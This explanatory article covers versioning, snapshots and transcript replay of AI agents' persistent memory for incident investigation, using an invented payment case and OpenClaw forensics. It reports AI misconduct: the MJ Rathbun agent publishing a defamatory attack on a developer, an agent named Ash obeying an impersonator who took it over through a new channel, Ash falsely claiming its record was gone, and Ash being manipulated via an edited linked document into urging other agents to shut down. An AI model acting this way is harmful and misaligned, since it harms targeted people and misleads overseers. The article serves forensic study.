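# Versioning and snapshotting the persistent memory of AI agents for later investigation

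## What agent memory is and how it changes

The persistent memory of an AI agent is information that the agent stores outside its model and can read in later sessions. This information is kept in a memory store, which may be a folder of files, a database or a hosted service. Agents rewrite their memory as they work, and the people and programs around them change it too. A version is the saved content of one memory, or of a whole store, after a particular change. A snapshot is a copy of a whole store at one moment. Both help operators undo mistakes. Investigators also need them because the memory they find after an incident may differ from the memory the agent acted on.

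### Agents, sessions and the context window

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. The model receives text and produces a response, which may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or send a payment. A program executes the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) represents each step of this loop as a triple of the model's input, its response and the tools' output. Memory stored outside the model can influence a response only through the input.

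The context window is the text that a model receives when it produces an output. It typically holds standing instructions from the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent), the conversation so far, recent tool results and any memory that the agent or its software has fetched. Its size is limited, and the model's performance can drop as the window fills, even before it reaches the limit. Software for long tasks therefore often compacts the conversation by replacing its older parts with a summary.

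An agent's context is lost when a session ends. A session transcript, the saved record of an agent's messages and tool calls in one session, may survive, but it is not in the model's context in the next session unless something loads it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "episodic" agents, which discard what they learned at the end of each task, with agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier sessions. An investigator can in principle confine the inquiry to one session if the agent is episodic, but if it has persistent memory, a note from weeks before may have caused the bad action.

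Developers could instead train new experience into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that such updates cost more and that an experience spread over the weights is hard to locate, trace to its source or delete. External entries stay separate, so people and programs can retrieve, revise and version them one at a time.

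### Scratchpad files, vector databases and hosted stores

A scratchpad file is a text file where an agent keeps and edits its working notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers building on the company's Claude models, gives the model a folder named /memories and six commands: view, create, str_replace (swap one passage for another), insert, delete and rename. The model requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. The model automatically receives an instruction to look in the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context window "might be reset at any moment". None of the six commands restores an earlier version of a file, so a file has a history only if the developer's application keeps one.

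Searching by meaning requires a different kind of store. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and software can compare these lists to find texts with similar meanings. A vector database stores embeddings and returns the entries closest to a query. An agent that searches for how much it may send to a supplier can then find a note headed "payment limit", even though the two share almost no words. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, keeps memory in plain text files by default, but its *Memory overview* lists LanceDB as an optional memory engine. The LanceDB plugin captures new memories automatically and recalls them by comparing embeddings.

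A hosted memory store is one that a provider runs as a service. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a hosted store that appears to the agent as an ordinary directory, which it reads and writes with its usual file tools. Operators can edit the same memories through an API. Every change creates a new version and leaves earlier versions intact, although an operator can erase an old version's content, for instance to remove a leaked password. The agent's reads and writes appear in the session's event stream.

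Other hosted services do more of the memory work for the agent. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service in which the application submits a raw conversation and a model extracts the items worth keeping. To answer a later query, a model writes a reply based on the best-matching memories, so the text the agent receives may not match any stored entry word for word.

### Who changes a memory, and how

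Adding an entry changes memory the least, because the earlier text stays in place. Agents often add entries unprompted. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model chooses what to note down as it works, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Users can also ask it to remember something. Operators load reference material into a hosted store before any agent runs. The surrounding software can also trigger an addition. For example, just before OpenClaw compacts a long conversation, it runs a silent turn to remind the agent to save anything important.

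Overwriting loses the old text unless something copies it first. In Anthropic's example of str_replace, "Favorite color: blue" becomes "Favorite color: green", and the file no longer contains the old value. OpenClaw recommends replacing a changed preference in place in its file of user preferences, so that the agent never loads two contradictory directives, and putting any dated history in the daily notes. In Cloudflare's service, a new fact on a topic supersedes the old one, but the service keeps both and recall favours the latest. The agent's next task goes much the same way under either design, but an investigator can recover the old value directly only from Cloudflare's.

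Agents delete memory files they consider out of date, users remove notes by hand, and Anthropic advises developers who implement the memory tool to periodically delete files that have gone unread for a long time. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a retention period but, according to Anthropic, exempts memory files from this cleanup, so a note can outlast the only record of the conversation that produced it.

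Consolidation means merging, summarising or rewriting stored memories into fewer or shorter ones. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) gives its purpose as better coherence and less redundancy. Two documented systems differ on the point that matters most to an investigator, namely what becomes of the original:

- Anthropic's *Dreams* are jobs that an operator starts. Each reads one memory store and between 1 and 100 past transcripts, merges duplicates and replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged.
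- OpenClaw's *Dreaming* is a scheduled job, on by default and set for 03:00 every day. It edits the live long-term memory file, MEMORY.md. A model selects additions, merges and replacements, and a separate program applies them. That program saves the previous text first, and by default it rejects a rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries.

If a job rewrites memory in place without saving a copy, only the rewritten version remains. Ding and colleagues warn that consolidation can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even when the summary still scores well on general tests of recall. Later experiments measured such losses.

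With so many possible writers, it is seldom clear from a memory's current text who wrote it. Provenance is the record of where a memory came from and who or what wrote or changed it. A "last modified" mark is a minimal form of provenance. OpenClaw records the time and session of the latest tracked write to a memory file, and it does not automatically use files it has marked as untrusted. Its developers caution that the recorded session may be later than the one that made the file untrusted.

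### An invented example: the supplier payment

Later sections return to the following invented case. A company lets an agent pay its suppliers. For one supplier, the true payment limit is 5,000 euros from 1 March.

| Time | Event | Limit in the memory store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | The agent records the limit | 5,000 |
| 5 March, 14:00 | The agent misreads an email and changes the entry | 50,000 |
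| 6 March, 10:12 | The agent pays the supplier 42,000 euros | 50,000 |
| 7 March, 02:00 | A scheduled consolidation job restores the old figure | 5,000 |
| 9 March | An investigator reads the store | 5,000 |

When the agent paid 42,000, the limit in its memory was 50,000, so the payment was within the limit. The investigator sees a limit of 5,000 and wrongly concludes that the agent ignored its memory. Because of this mistake, the company might spend weeks making the agent obey its limits more strictly, when the weak point was that an email could change a limit.

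A recorded belief is a claim that the agent's memory held as current at a given time, whether or not the agent read it. From 14:00 on 5 March until 02:00 on 7 March, the recorded belief was that the limit was 50,000. Valid time, the period in which a fact was true in the world, is separate from transaction time, the period in which the store recorded it as current.

Several kinds of record would have exposed the error. An event log is an append-only list of every change to a store, which software can replay to rebuild earlier states. Here the log would contain three changes, and replaying the first two would give the store as it was when the agent paid. An as-of query returns what a store contained at a given past time. For 6 March at 10:12, it would return 50,000.

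Whether a snapshot helps depends more on when it was taken. A copy from midnight before the payment would show the wrong figure, but nightly copies would have missed it if it had been in the store only from 14:00 to 18:00 one day. Rollback makes an earlier version of a store current again. This repair changes the store once more, so an investigator would want a copy beforehand.

### What "the agent believed" can mean

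People use "what the agent believed" loosely to mean what the memory store held, what the agent or its software retrieved into the context window, or what the model relied on when it acted. Versioning preserves a record of what the store held and helps investigators work out what reached the context window, but it cannot establish what the model relied on. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a similar separation for performance tests, with distinct checks for preservation, access, utilisation and effect.

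Much of a memory store never reaches the model. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its MEMORY.md file, whichever comes first, and the model has to open its other notes itself. OpenClaw shortens an overlong MEMORY.md in the context window but leaves the file on disk unchanged. It also continues the turn without project memories if automatic recall takes longer than one second. Even if every version of a memory file was saved, a payment limit on line 230 could therefore have been missing from the context when the agent made a payment.

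An old version of the memory shows what the agent could have retrieved, but an investigator also needs a record of the session to find out what it did retrieve. Even a transcript may omit some of this, because some agent software inserts memory into a request to the model without saving it in its own history. To capture these insertions, Xu and colleagues recorded requests at the point where they are sent to the model.

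Memory loaded into the context window may still have no effect on what the agent does. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats loaded memory as context and that nothing enforces it. Xu and colleagues tried to measure how much delivered memory agents use, based on 8,000 recorded runs with three memory systems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of 500 programming tasks. A judge model compared each delivered entry with what the agent could already see and with what it did afterwards. Most entries were irrelevant to the task, and the agents left between 51 and 80 per cent of the relevant ones unused, depending on the memory system.

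These percentages are based on a model's judgement and come only from programming, so they can't be assumed to hold for payments. But in any field, an action that matches a memory does not prove that the agent used that memory. The agent may have had the same information from another source or already planned the action.

An agent's stated reasons do not establish which memories affected its answer either. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of undue deference to memory, includes cases in which the agent recognised the newer memory but an outdated one still affected its answer. Counting retrievals does not help either. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if an agent retrieved a memory in every logged run, it is impossible to determine from the log how much that memory contributed, because there is no run without it for comparison.

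Deliberate reruns come closer to showing whether the memory entry caused the payment. An investigator could give the agent the store as it stood on 6 March, present the same invoice many times, then repeat the test with the limit set to 5,000. Versioning preserves the old memory needed for this test. If the agent paid 42,000 euros under the higher limit and refused under the lower one, that would be good evidence that the entry generally governs its payments. It would not establish that the entry did so on the morning in question, because the agent may have made the same payment without looking at the limit.

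## Cases in which agents changed their own memory

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw and took its personality from SOUL.md, a text file that it could edit. Its operator later released the file but not its change history, so outsiders cannot tell what the file contained when the agent wrote the post. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which OpenClaw agents rewrote their own memory that same month, but the session logs from that study survive.

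### The MJ Rathbun case

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts that volunteers help maintain. According to the developer Simon Willison (2026), a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change to its code in response to a request for a minor speed improvement, labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal because a policy required human contribution, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* explains. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

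Shambaugh had no access to the agent's machine, so he worked from public traces. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, he says Robert Lehmann answered his call for forensic tools with a way to collect the account's activity from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. The agent published its attack 8 hours into this period, which also included the code proposal and the apology.

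Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern does make it unlikely that a person did all this by hand, but someone could have given the agent one instruction at the start and left it to work. Shambaugh accepted that the session might have begun with orders to hit back at anyone who got in the way. He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, because "we need to see the history of its SOUL.md document".

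The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh sets out in a later post on The Shamblog, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. As a result, no one company's logs would cover the whole case.

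The operator said they gave the agent very little guidance. Most of their messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they did not order the attack or read it before it was posted, and that when the agent reported the angry reactions, they told it only to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The operator also published the text of SOUL.md. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions and push back against people who try to intimidate it. The file ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." OpenClaw's default version also instructs the agent to modify the file, so this line is no sign of unusual intent. The operator could not say when two of the more combative lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added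 or changed. They said that the agent had spent some time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had absorbed material there.

A second copy of the file appeared in a post on the agent's blog. It matches the operator's copy but lacks the last several lines. The match is weak corroboration, because the operator could also publish on that blog. Both copies became public after the attack, so neither shows what the file contained on the day it happened.

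### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave each a probability:

- The agent wrote and published the post with no instruction, review or approval from the operator (75 per cent).
- The operator told the agent to write the post, or saw it happening and approved (20 per cent).
- There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it (5 per cent).

Shambaugh bases his case for autonomy on many small clues. The agent researched him and produced two posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have by hand, and the posts contained obvious fabrications. Their writing is typical of a language model, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and different apostrophes. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which is odd behaviour for a troll. On the other side, the operator is anonymous,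 may have made up the whole account, including SOUL.md, and could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists. For the remaining 5 per cent, he points out that nobody had seen this type of attack before, and that a Tsinghua University study estimated that 54 per cent of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots.

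Much of this evidence counts strongly against a human having written the text, but an agent acting on orders would have written just as fast and in the same style. To separate an autonomous agent from a directed one, Shambaugh must rely mainly on motive and on what the operator and the agent said afterwards. The agent's own account is unreliable. In one GitHub comment it wrote that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh warned against relying heavily on what it said. His 75 per cent is therefore a careful personal estimate by the target of the attack. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) adds no independent evidence, since it is a copy of his post, filed under an incident title that includes the word "Allegedly".

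Shambaugh divides the autonomous explanation into two possibilities. The operator may have written SOUL.md, the agent's personality file, more or less as published, which would make the attack a predictable result of negligence. Or the agent may have drifted into its combative character by repeatedly editing the file. He does not give separate odds for the two, but thinks the operator wrote several lines and the agent changed and added others.

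### What a file history would have settled

A dated history would have shown whether the published file was the one in use when the agent wrote its post. Shambaugh counts SOUL.md as evidence for autonomy because its "core truths" explain the agent's behaviour. That argument holds only if the lines were already there. If "Don't stand down" entered the file the following day, after people had begun to criticise the agent, it would be a result of the quarrel rather than a cause. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw inserts SOUL.md into the context window on every turn, so an investigator who knew which version was on disk when the agent wrote the post could be fairly confident of what the model had received.

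An attributed history would also have recorded whether the operator or the agent made each change. This matters differently for different lines.

| Line in SOUL.md | Evidence without a history | What a dated, attributed history would add |
|---|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The grammar suggests a human author | Whether the operator typed it, and whether it was there from the start |
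| "Don't stand down" | The operator does not know when it appeared | Its date relative to the attack, and the session that produced it if the agent wrote it |
| "Champion Free Speech" | The misspelling "ammendment" suggests a human author, but the operator does not know when the line appeared | Who wrote it, and so whether the operator's account is reliable |
| "If you change this file, tell the user" | Shambaugh lists it as a point in favour of an operator-written file | The dates of any edits by the agent, to compare with its messages to the operator |
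| "This file is yours to evolve" | OpenClaw's default file has a similar instruction | How often the agent acted on it |

The free-speech line would be the most useful one to trace. If it had come from the operator's own account, their claim not to know its origin would be much less credible, and so would the rest of their story. If the agent had added it after a session on Moltbook, the drift explanation would be much more plausible. But an operator can dictate a sentence in chat and have the agent put it in the file, and the history would then list the agent as the writer. Only the session transcript would show where the sentence came from.

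A history of SOUL.md would not have captured private instructions. The operator could have sent the agent a direct message telling it to retaliate, without editing the file, and Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond GitHub. The history could have helped a great deal in dividing his 75 per cent between operator-written and self-edited, but little in shifting probability between the 75 and the 20. It could have done that only by revealing something incriminating, such as an order to retaliate that the operator had added an hour before the post, and the absence of such an edit would prove very little.

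A version history would also not establish that a particular line caused the post. Investigators could test the influence of "Don't stand down" by rerunning the agent with and without it, but they would need to know which model was running at the time, because the operator kept switching models and the same file may affect two models differently.

A history kept only on the operator's machine would have had the same weakness as SOUL.md itself, because someone willing to invent the file could also have invented its past versions. The GitHub activity is stronger evidence because a third party stored it. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account so that a public record of the incident would remain.

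### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, a command line and persistent memory. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. As in the Rathbun case, the agents could modify their own memory and operating instructions, but in this case outsiders can look up many of the changes.

The project's online dashboard, Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), covers three of the agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, over 22 days in February 2026. It lists 335 sessions and 71 writes to MEMORY.md, or about one write per agent per day. The introduction gives 707 as the number of files the agents wrote, but the counter showing that figure is labelled ".md file edits". The label is almost certainly right, since the dashboard has another counter for unique files. Repeated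 edits to one file would therefore each add to the total. Only 77 of the edits were made in sessions from the study's published cases, so roughly nine in ten came from the agents' other activity.

The edit history appears to come from session logs. Shapira (2026) explains on the *Agents of Chaos* website that Chris Wendler, who owned Ash, gave the coding agent Claude Code the OpenClaw session logs of five agents and directed it to build the site and check the paper against the logs. The dashboard is consistent with this, since each edit opens the session it belongs to. Ash's history is safer to follow than Doug's or Mira's, because those two agents prepared their own logs and sent Wendler cleaned-up and redacted versions with minimal involvement from their owner. That may be harmless in a research project, but after a real incident an investigator would not want the agent under suspicion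 to edit the evidence.

One of Ash's changes took place on 11 February, after a researcher who did not own the agent changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where Ash had already refused this person's requests, it noticed that the user ID was the same and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the name and followed orders to change its memory and configuration files, rename itself and reassign administrative access.

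The Agents of Chaos dashboard shows the full text of MEMORY.md at three points: a version from 4 February, before the attack, and two that Ash wrote ten minutes apart during it. In the last version, the agent's name is "Amber" and the attacker still controls the contents. A reader can compare the file before and during the takeover and identify the session that changed it. A nightly copy would have captured at most one of the two versions from the attack. A file history alone would probably have recorded Ash as the writer of both, so an investigator needs the link to the session to trace the changes to the person who gave the orders.

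The repair is much less well documented. Ash got its name back in a separate recovery session, but the dashboard shows no overwrite of MEMORY.md in that session. The repair may have changed only other files, or someone may have restored the memory in a way the dashboard does not count as an overwrite, such as a shell command. During setup, the researchers also sometimes had a separate coding agent work directly on an agent's machine, and those changes would not normally appear in OpenClaw's session logs. An edit history taken from an agent's logs can therefore record the agent's own edits in detail but omit changes that people or other programs made to the same files.

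In another case, Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them, Alex Loftus, used this to press it for larger and larger concessions. Ash deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from MEMORY.md and from its daily logs. OpenClaw describes the daily logs as append-only, but evidently nothing stopped Ash from removing text from them. Ash then refused to show Loftus the whole memory file and offered him the git diff instead, a comparison from its version-control software that would list the deleted lines. The old text was therefore still recoverable, which is useful to an investigator but a problem for the people who wanted their names removed.

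Ash also said that "the record is gone". Another researcher showed that this was untrue, because Ash had acknowledged knowing Loftus in a private conversation. The names were no longer in Ash's memory files, but the context window of the current session still held the conversation about them. An agent's statements about what it has forgotten are not good evidence, so an investigator needs to check the files, their history and the session separately.

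Versioning the memory file can also miss changes to an agent's instructions if the file contains only a link to them, because the link can stay the same while the instructions change. One researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document online, and he later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in certain ways, including one on which it was supposed to get other agents to shut down.

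The wording of those instructions mattered. The paper states that Ash "readily complied", but the revised web edition of *Agents of Chaos* corrects this. Ash refused roughly half the time, and the researcher then rephrased the document, sometimes using the refusal to do so, until Ash complied. To explain why Ash sometimes refused and sometimes complied, an investigator would need the text of the linked document at each attempt, which the history of MEMORY.md does not contain.

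Case reports like these can show that an agent's memory sometimes changes between an action and the investigation, and that the surviving records may be too incomplete to reverse the change, but they don't show how often this happens. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, and their participants attacked the agents on purpose; they say they did not try to estimate failure rates. The Rathbun case came to light because the agent publicly attacked someone who happened to have the skills to investigate. When an agent rewrites its memory and nothing visibly goes wrong, usually no one reports it.

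## What can be recovered from an agent without versioned memory

An investigator who has the agent's machine may be able to rebuild old versions of its memory files even if nobody saved any. The session transcripts contain the tool calls with which the agent read and changed those files, and replaying the calls gives the earlier text. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes this method in a forensic study of OpenClaw. The method fails when something other than the agent's file tools changes the memory, and it needs transcripts that may no longer exist.

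### How Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They performed one action at a time, such as setting up the agent, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having it start subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). After each action they saved a complete copy of the disk and compared it with the previous copy. A script listed the files that had appeared, disappeared or changed in name, content or timestamp, and a filter removed the changes that the operating system makes on its own.

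The researchers first used static code analysis, reading OpenClaw's source code to find out where the program stores its data. They later checked the contents of the changed files against what they had typed in.

The researchers had disk images with a copy of every memory file before and after each action, which an investigator who arrives after an incident lacks. The investigator can still use the resulting catalogue of file locations and formats with a single disk image. Gruber and Hilgert also published a program that merges events from OpenClaw's logs, transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline. They did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or study how long the traces last in everyday use.

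### What OpenClaw leaves on the disk

Six kinds of record in the version they studied are relevant to past memory:

| Record | Contents | What it shows about the past |
|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md | Long-term memory, which OpenClaw inserts into the context window itself | Only the current text |
| Daily files, one per date | Notes the agent adds, for instance when a user says "remember this" | Dated notes, provided that nobody has edited them since |
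| Search index in SQLite, a database kept in a single file | Passages from memory files with their embeddings | Which passages a search by meaning could find |
| Numbered backups of openclaw.json | Earlier settings, with the time of the last change | Which model, channels and permissions the agent had |
| Session transcripts | Messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results | Old file contents that the agent read or wrote |
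| Runtime logs | The start and end of tool calls, among other events | Whether a transcript is complete, for about a day |

OpenClaw keeps dated backups of openclaw.json, the settings file that determines which model the agent uses, but had none for the memory file, which might contain a payment limit. To estimate the settings at the time of an incident, an investigator takes the most recent copy of openclaw.json that was last changed before the incident.

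The runtime logs disappear first. OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when its logging starts or when someone changes the logging settings. Logs may therefore last longer on a machine that has been running without interruption, and an investigator who restarts the agent to inspect it could delete them. Surviving logs help check the transcript, because each tool call has an identifier that should appear in both. A call that is in the log but missing from the transcript suggests that someone altered the transcript.

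Deleting a session does less damage. In the version studied, OpenClaw removed the session from its index but only renamed the transcript, adding "deleted" and the time to the file name. An investigator who relies on the index would overlook the transcript.

### Rebuilding a file step by step

Gruber and Hilgert explain the principle of the method briefly and do not report a test of its accuracy. In practice, it would involve four steps:

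1. Collect all of the agent's transcripts, including those of deleted sessions, scheduled tasks and subagents, and sort their file operations by time. Any of these sessions may have changed the memory files.
2. Find a moment when the full text of the file is known. This could be a read that returned the whole file, a write that replaced it completely, or a backup copy.
3. Apply each later write and edit in order, up to the incident. Tool results carry an error flag, so the investigator can leave out calls that failed.
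4. Continue the replay to the next time the agent read the file, and compare the replayed text with the text it received.

Suppose the supplier-payment agent from the invented example ran on OpenClaw and kept two facts about the supplier in MEMORY.md: who approves payments and what the limit is. The transcripts contain one read, three edits and then a second read.

| Time | In the transcripts | Replayed file |
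|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 17:00 | The agent reads the whole file | Approver: Weber |
| 3 March, 09:00 | Edit 1 adds a limit of 5,000 | Approver: Weber. Limit: 5,000 |
| 4 March, 11:30 | Edit 2 replaces Weber with Ortiz | Approver: Ortiz. Limit: 5,000 |
| 5 March, 14:00 | Edit 3 replaces 5,000 with 50,000 | Approver: Ortiz. Limit: 50,000 |
| 6 March, 10:12 | The agent pays 42,000 euros | Approver: Ortiz. Limit: 50,000 |
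| 6 March, 16:00 | The agent reads the whole file | Approver: Ortiz. Limit: 50,000 |

The second read returns the same text as the replay, so the investigator has good reason to think the limit was 50,000 when the agent paid. The file on disk on 9 March is a worse check because the consolidation job restored the old limit of 5,000 on 7 March. An investigator who expected that file to match the replay would reject a correct reconstruction. The read closest to the incident is usually the best comparison because the file has had less time to change.

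The investigator would also find the misread email in the transcripts, a few lines above edit 3. If the operator of MJ Rathbun had released the agent's transcripts, outsiders could have dated the agent's own edits to SOUL.md in the same way.

### A direct edit by the user

A transcript is an incomplete event log. Gruber and Hilgert point out that replaying it cannot account for changes people make directly to the files.

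Suppose the finance manager opened MEMORY.md in a text editor at 08:30 on 6 March and lowered the limit to 40,000. The agent wasn't involved, so the transcripts don't record the change and the replay still gives a limit of 50,000 at 10:12. The investigator concludes that the payment was within the recorded limit, when it was actually 2,000 euros over and the investigator should be asking why the agent made it anyway.

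The read at 16:00 exposes the mistake, because it now returns 40,000. But it shows only that something changed the limit between 14:00 on 5 March and 16:00 on 6 March. The payment falls inside that period, so the investigator still does not know which limit was in the file when the agent paid. Several things could settle it:

- The agent may have read the file during the payment session, in which case the transcript contains the text it received.
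- The saved reasoning may mention a limit of 40,000. This depends on the model provider, since OpenClaw can save only the reasoning it receives, and some providers return summaries in place of the full text.
- The file's modification time would normally give the time of the last change. Here it is no use, because the consolidation job changed the file again the next day.
- The manager may remember making the change.

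A failed edit can reveal the same problem. If the agent later tried to replace "50,000" and the tool returned an error because that text was not in the file, the replay must have gone wrong earlier.

Some direct edits leave no sign. If the manager put the limit back to 50,000 at noon, the read at 16:00 would match the replay, and the investigator would take this as confirmation of the replay. If the agent rewrote the whole file before reading it again, the rewrite would erase the manager's figure before it appeared in any transcript.

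The check is also weakest for MEMORY.md, the most important file. OpenClaw itself loads this file into the context window, so the agent rarely needs to open it with a tool, and the transcripts may contain few reads of it. The version that Gruber and Hilgert studied instructed the agent to open the two most recent daily files at the start of each session, so an investigator can expect far more reads of those files.

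### Later versions of OpenClaw

OpenClaw now has a partial safeguard against unnoticed edits. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the program's record of the latest tracked write to MEMORY.md includes a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. The manager's edit would not update the record, so the hash would no longer match the file. OpenClaw would detect the mismatch at the agent's next tracked write and mark the file as untrusted.

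From this, an investigator can tell that an outside edit happened but not what it changed, because the record holds no old text and each tracked write replaces the previous hash. The hash could also help verify a replay. If the text replayed up to the latest tracked write produces the recorded hash, the reconstruction is exactly correct at that point, although earlier stages could still be wrong.

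Other changes since the study have made replaying harder, because more programs now write to memory. A replay of the agent's write and edit calls already misses edits by the manager. It would also miss the changes OpenClaw's nightly dreaming job makes to MEMORY.md, though the saved copy of the previous text may help. The silent turn before compaction works on a private copy of the conversation, so its writes may also be missing from the ordinary transcript.

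Shell commands are a problem in any version. If the agent changes a memory file by running a command, the transcript includes the command, but the investigator has to work out how the command changed the file. This may be impossible if the command ran a script that no longer exists.

OpenClaw's developers wrote in a design plan that after one dreaming cycle there was no reliable way to trace a piece of memory text to the sessions it came from. The program now stores these links for entries it extracts automatically from sessions and keeps them when it merges entries. Handwritten notes and the agent's direct edits may still lack them.

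The replayed text can differ from the real file even without an outside edit. OpenClaw masks passwords, card numbers and other secrets when it stores a transcript, but the tool that writes the file receives the real values. If the agent saved a supplier's access key in its memory, the replay would produce a masked version of it. An investigator therefore has to ignore mismatches in masked passages and can't use the replay to recover the secrets.

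OpenClaw has also moved its transcripts. Gruber and Hilgert found each one in its own text file, but according to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, current transcripts are stored in a SQLite database for each agent, so the paths in the study apply only to older installations and archives. The database adds entries to a transcript without overwriting earlier ones, which makes the transcript suitable for replay.

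How long the transcripts survive depends on the type of session. By default, OpenClaw archives ordinary sessions after 30 days without activity but keeps their transcripts in the database, according to its *Store maintenance and retention*. It removes the sessions of isolated scheduled tasks after 24 hours, although an archived transcript may remain. If an agent's data exceeds a disk budget, 10 gigabytes by default, OpenClaw starts deleting the oldest archives of reset and deleted sessions.

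One missing transcript can make the replay misleading. If the session with edit 3 were missing, the replay would give a limit of 5,000 at the time of the payment. The investigator would get the same wrong figure from the file on disk, and only the read at 16:00 would contradict it.

### From the file to the context window

Even a perfect reconstruction of MEMORY.md does not show what text the model received. The version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert studied did not store the assembled context window. Its session index could include a list of the memory and instruction files that OpenClaw had inserted, with their names, locations and lengths in characters. They found this list unreliable because it could be missing or could describe only the latest state rather than the state at the time of the incident.

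The character counts can occasionally help distinguish versions. A version of MEMORY.md with a limit of 50,000 is one character longer than an otherwise identical version with a limit of 5,000, so an investigator could tell them apart by length. A version with the manager's limit of 40,000 would be the same length as the one with 50,000.

The transcript can contain more than the model's prompt did. When space runs short, OpenClaw drops old tool results from the prompt but keeps them in the transcript. An agent could therefore have read the limit early in a long session, and the limit could have been dropped from the prompt by the time the agent paid. Compaction also removes earlier conversation from the prompt, replacing it with a summary, but it leaves an entry in the transcript, so an investigator can see where this happened.

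OpenClaw has since closed part of this gap. OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* describes a recording function that captures the prompt, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context window) and the tools the model could use. The function is on by default, but an operator can turn it off. It keeps only the latest 10 mebibytes of each session (roughly 10 million characters of plain text), truncates very long passages and deletes runs more than 14 days old. An investigator who arrived on 9 March would have a fair chance of finding the context of the payment three days earlier, unless later records from a busy session had replaced it. An investigator who arrived in April would be too late, because the 14-day limit would have passed.

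Recovery is also harder because the same request does not always leave the same traces. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under fixed conditions, OpenClaw sometimes handled a reminder request by creating a scheduled task and sometimes by editing HEARTBEAT.md, a file of things for the agent to check periodically. They attribute these differences to random variation in the model's output, small differences in the assembled context and changing responses from outside services. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and memory entries varied.

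An investigator cannot recover a lost memory file by repeating the old conversation and seeing what the agent writes down. A missing trace is also weak evidence that something did not happen. A user may have asked for a reminder even if there is no scheduled task, so the investigator needs to look in the other places where the agent could have put it.

### Whether the method works for other agents

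One product is enough to show that software without versioned memory can leave the material for a reconstruction, but not how common this is. To see how far their findings might apply to other systems, Gruber and Hilgert sorted OpenClaw's traces into five categories (reasoning, identity and configuration, knowledge, communication, and actions) and checked whether the traces other researchers had reported for two related systems fit these categories.

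Gruber and Hilgert took the first set from Walker and colleagues' 2024 study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents that work together, and the second from Dragonas and colleagues' 2024 study of the ChatGPT mobile app, which they treat as a chat program and not an agent. Everything in both sets fitted the scheme, but this is only mild support for it, because the categories are broad and Gruber and Hilgert worked from published lists without examining either system themselves. They say that hands-on work with more agents is needed.

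The details of the comparison are less encouraging for anyone hoping to replay transcripts:

| System | Persistent memory found | Record of tool calls found | Could a replay work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Text files and a search index | Yes, with arguments and results | Yes, for changes made with the agent's file tools |
| AutoGen | None; conversations existed only in working memory | None; its developers had deprecated runtime logging | No |
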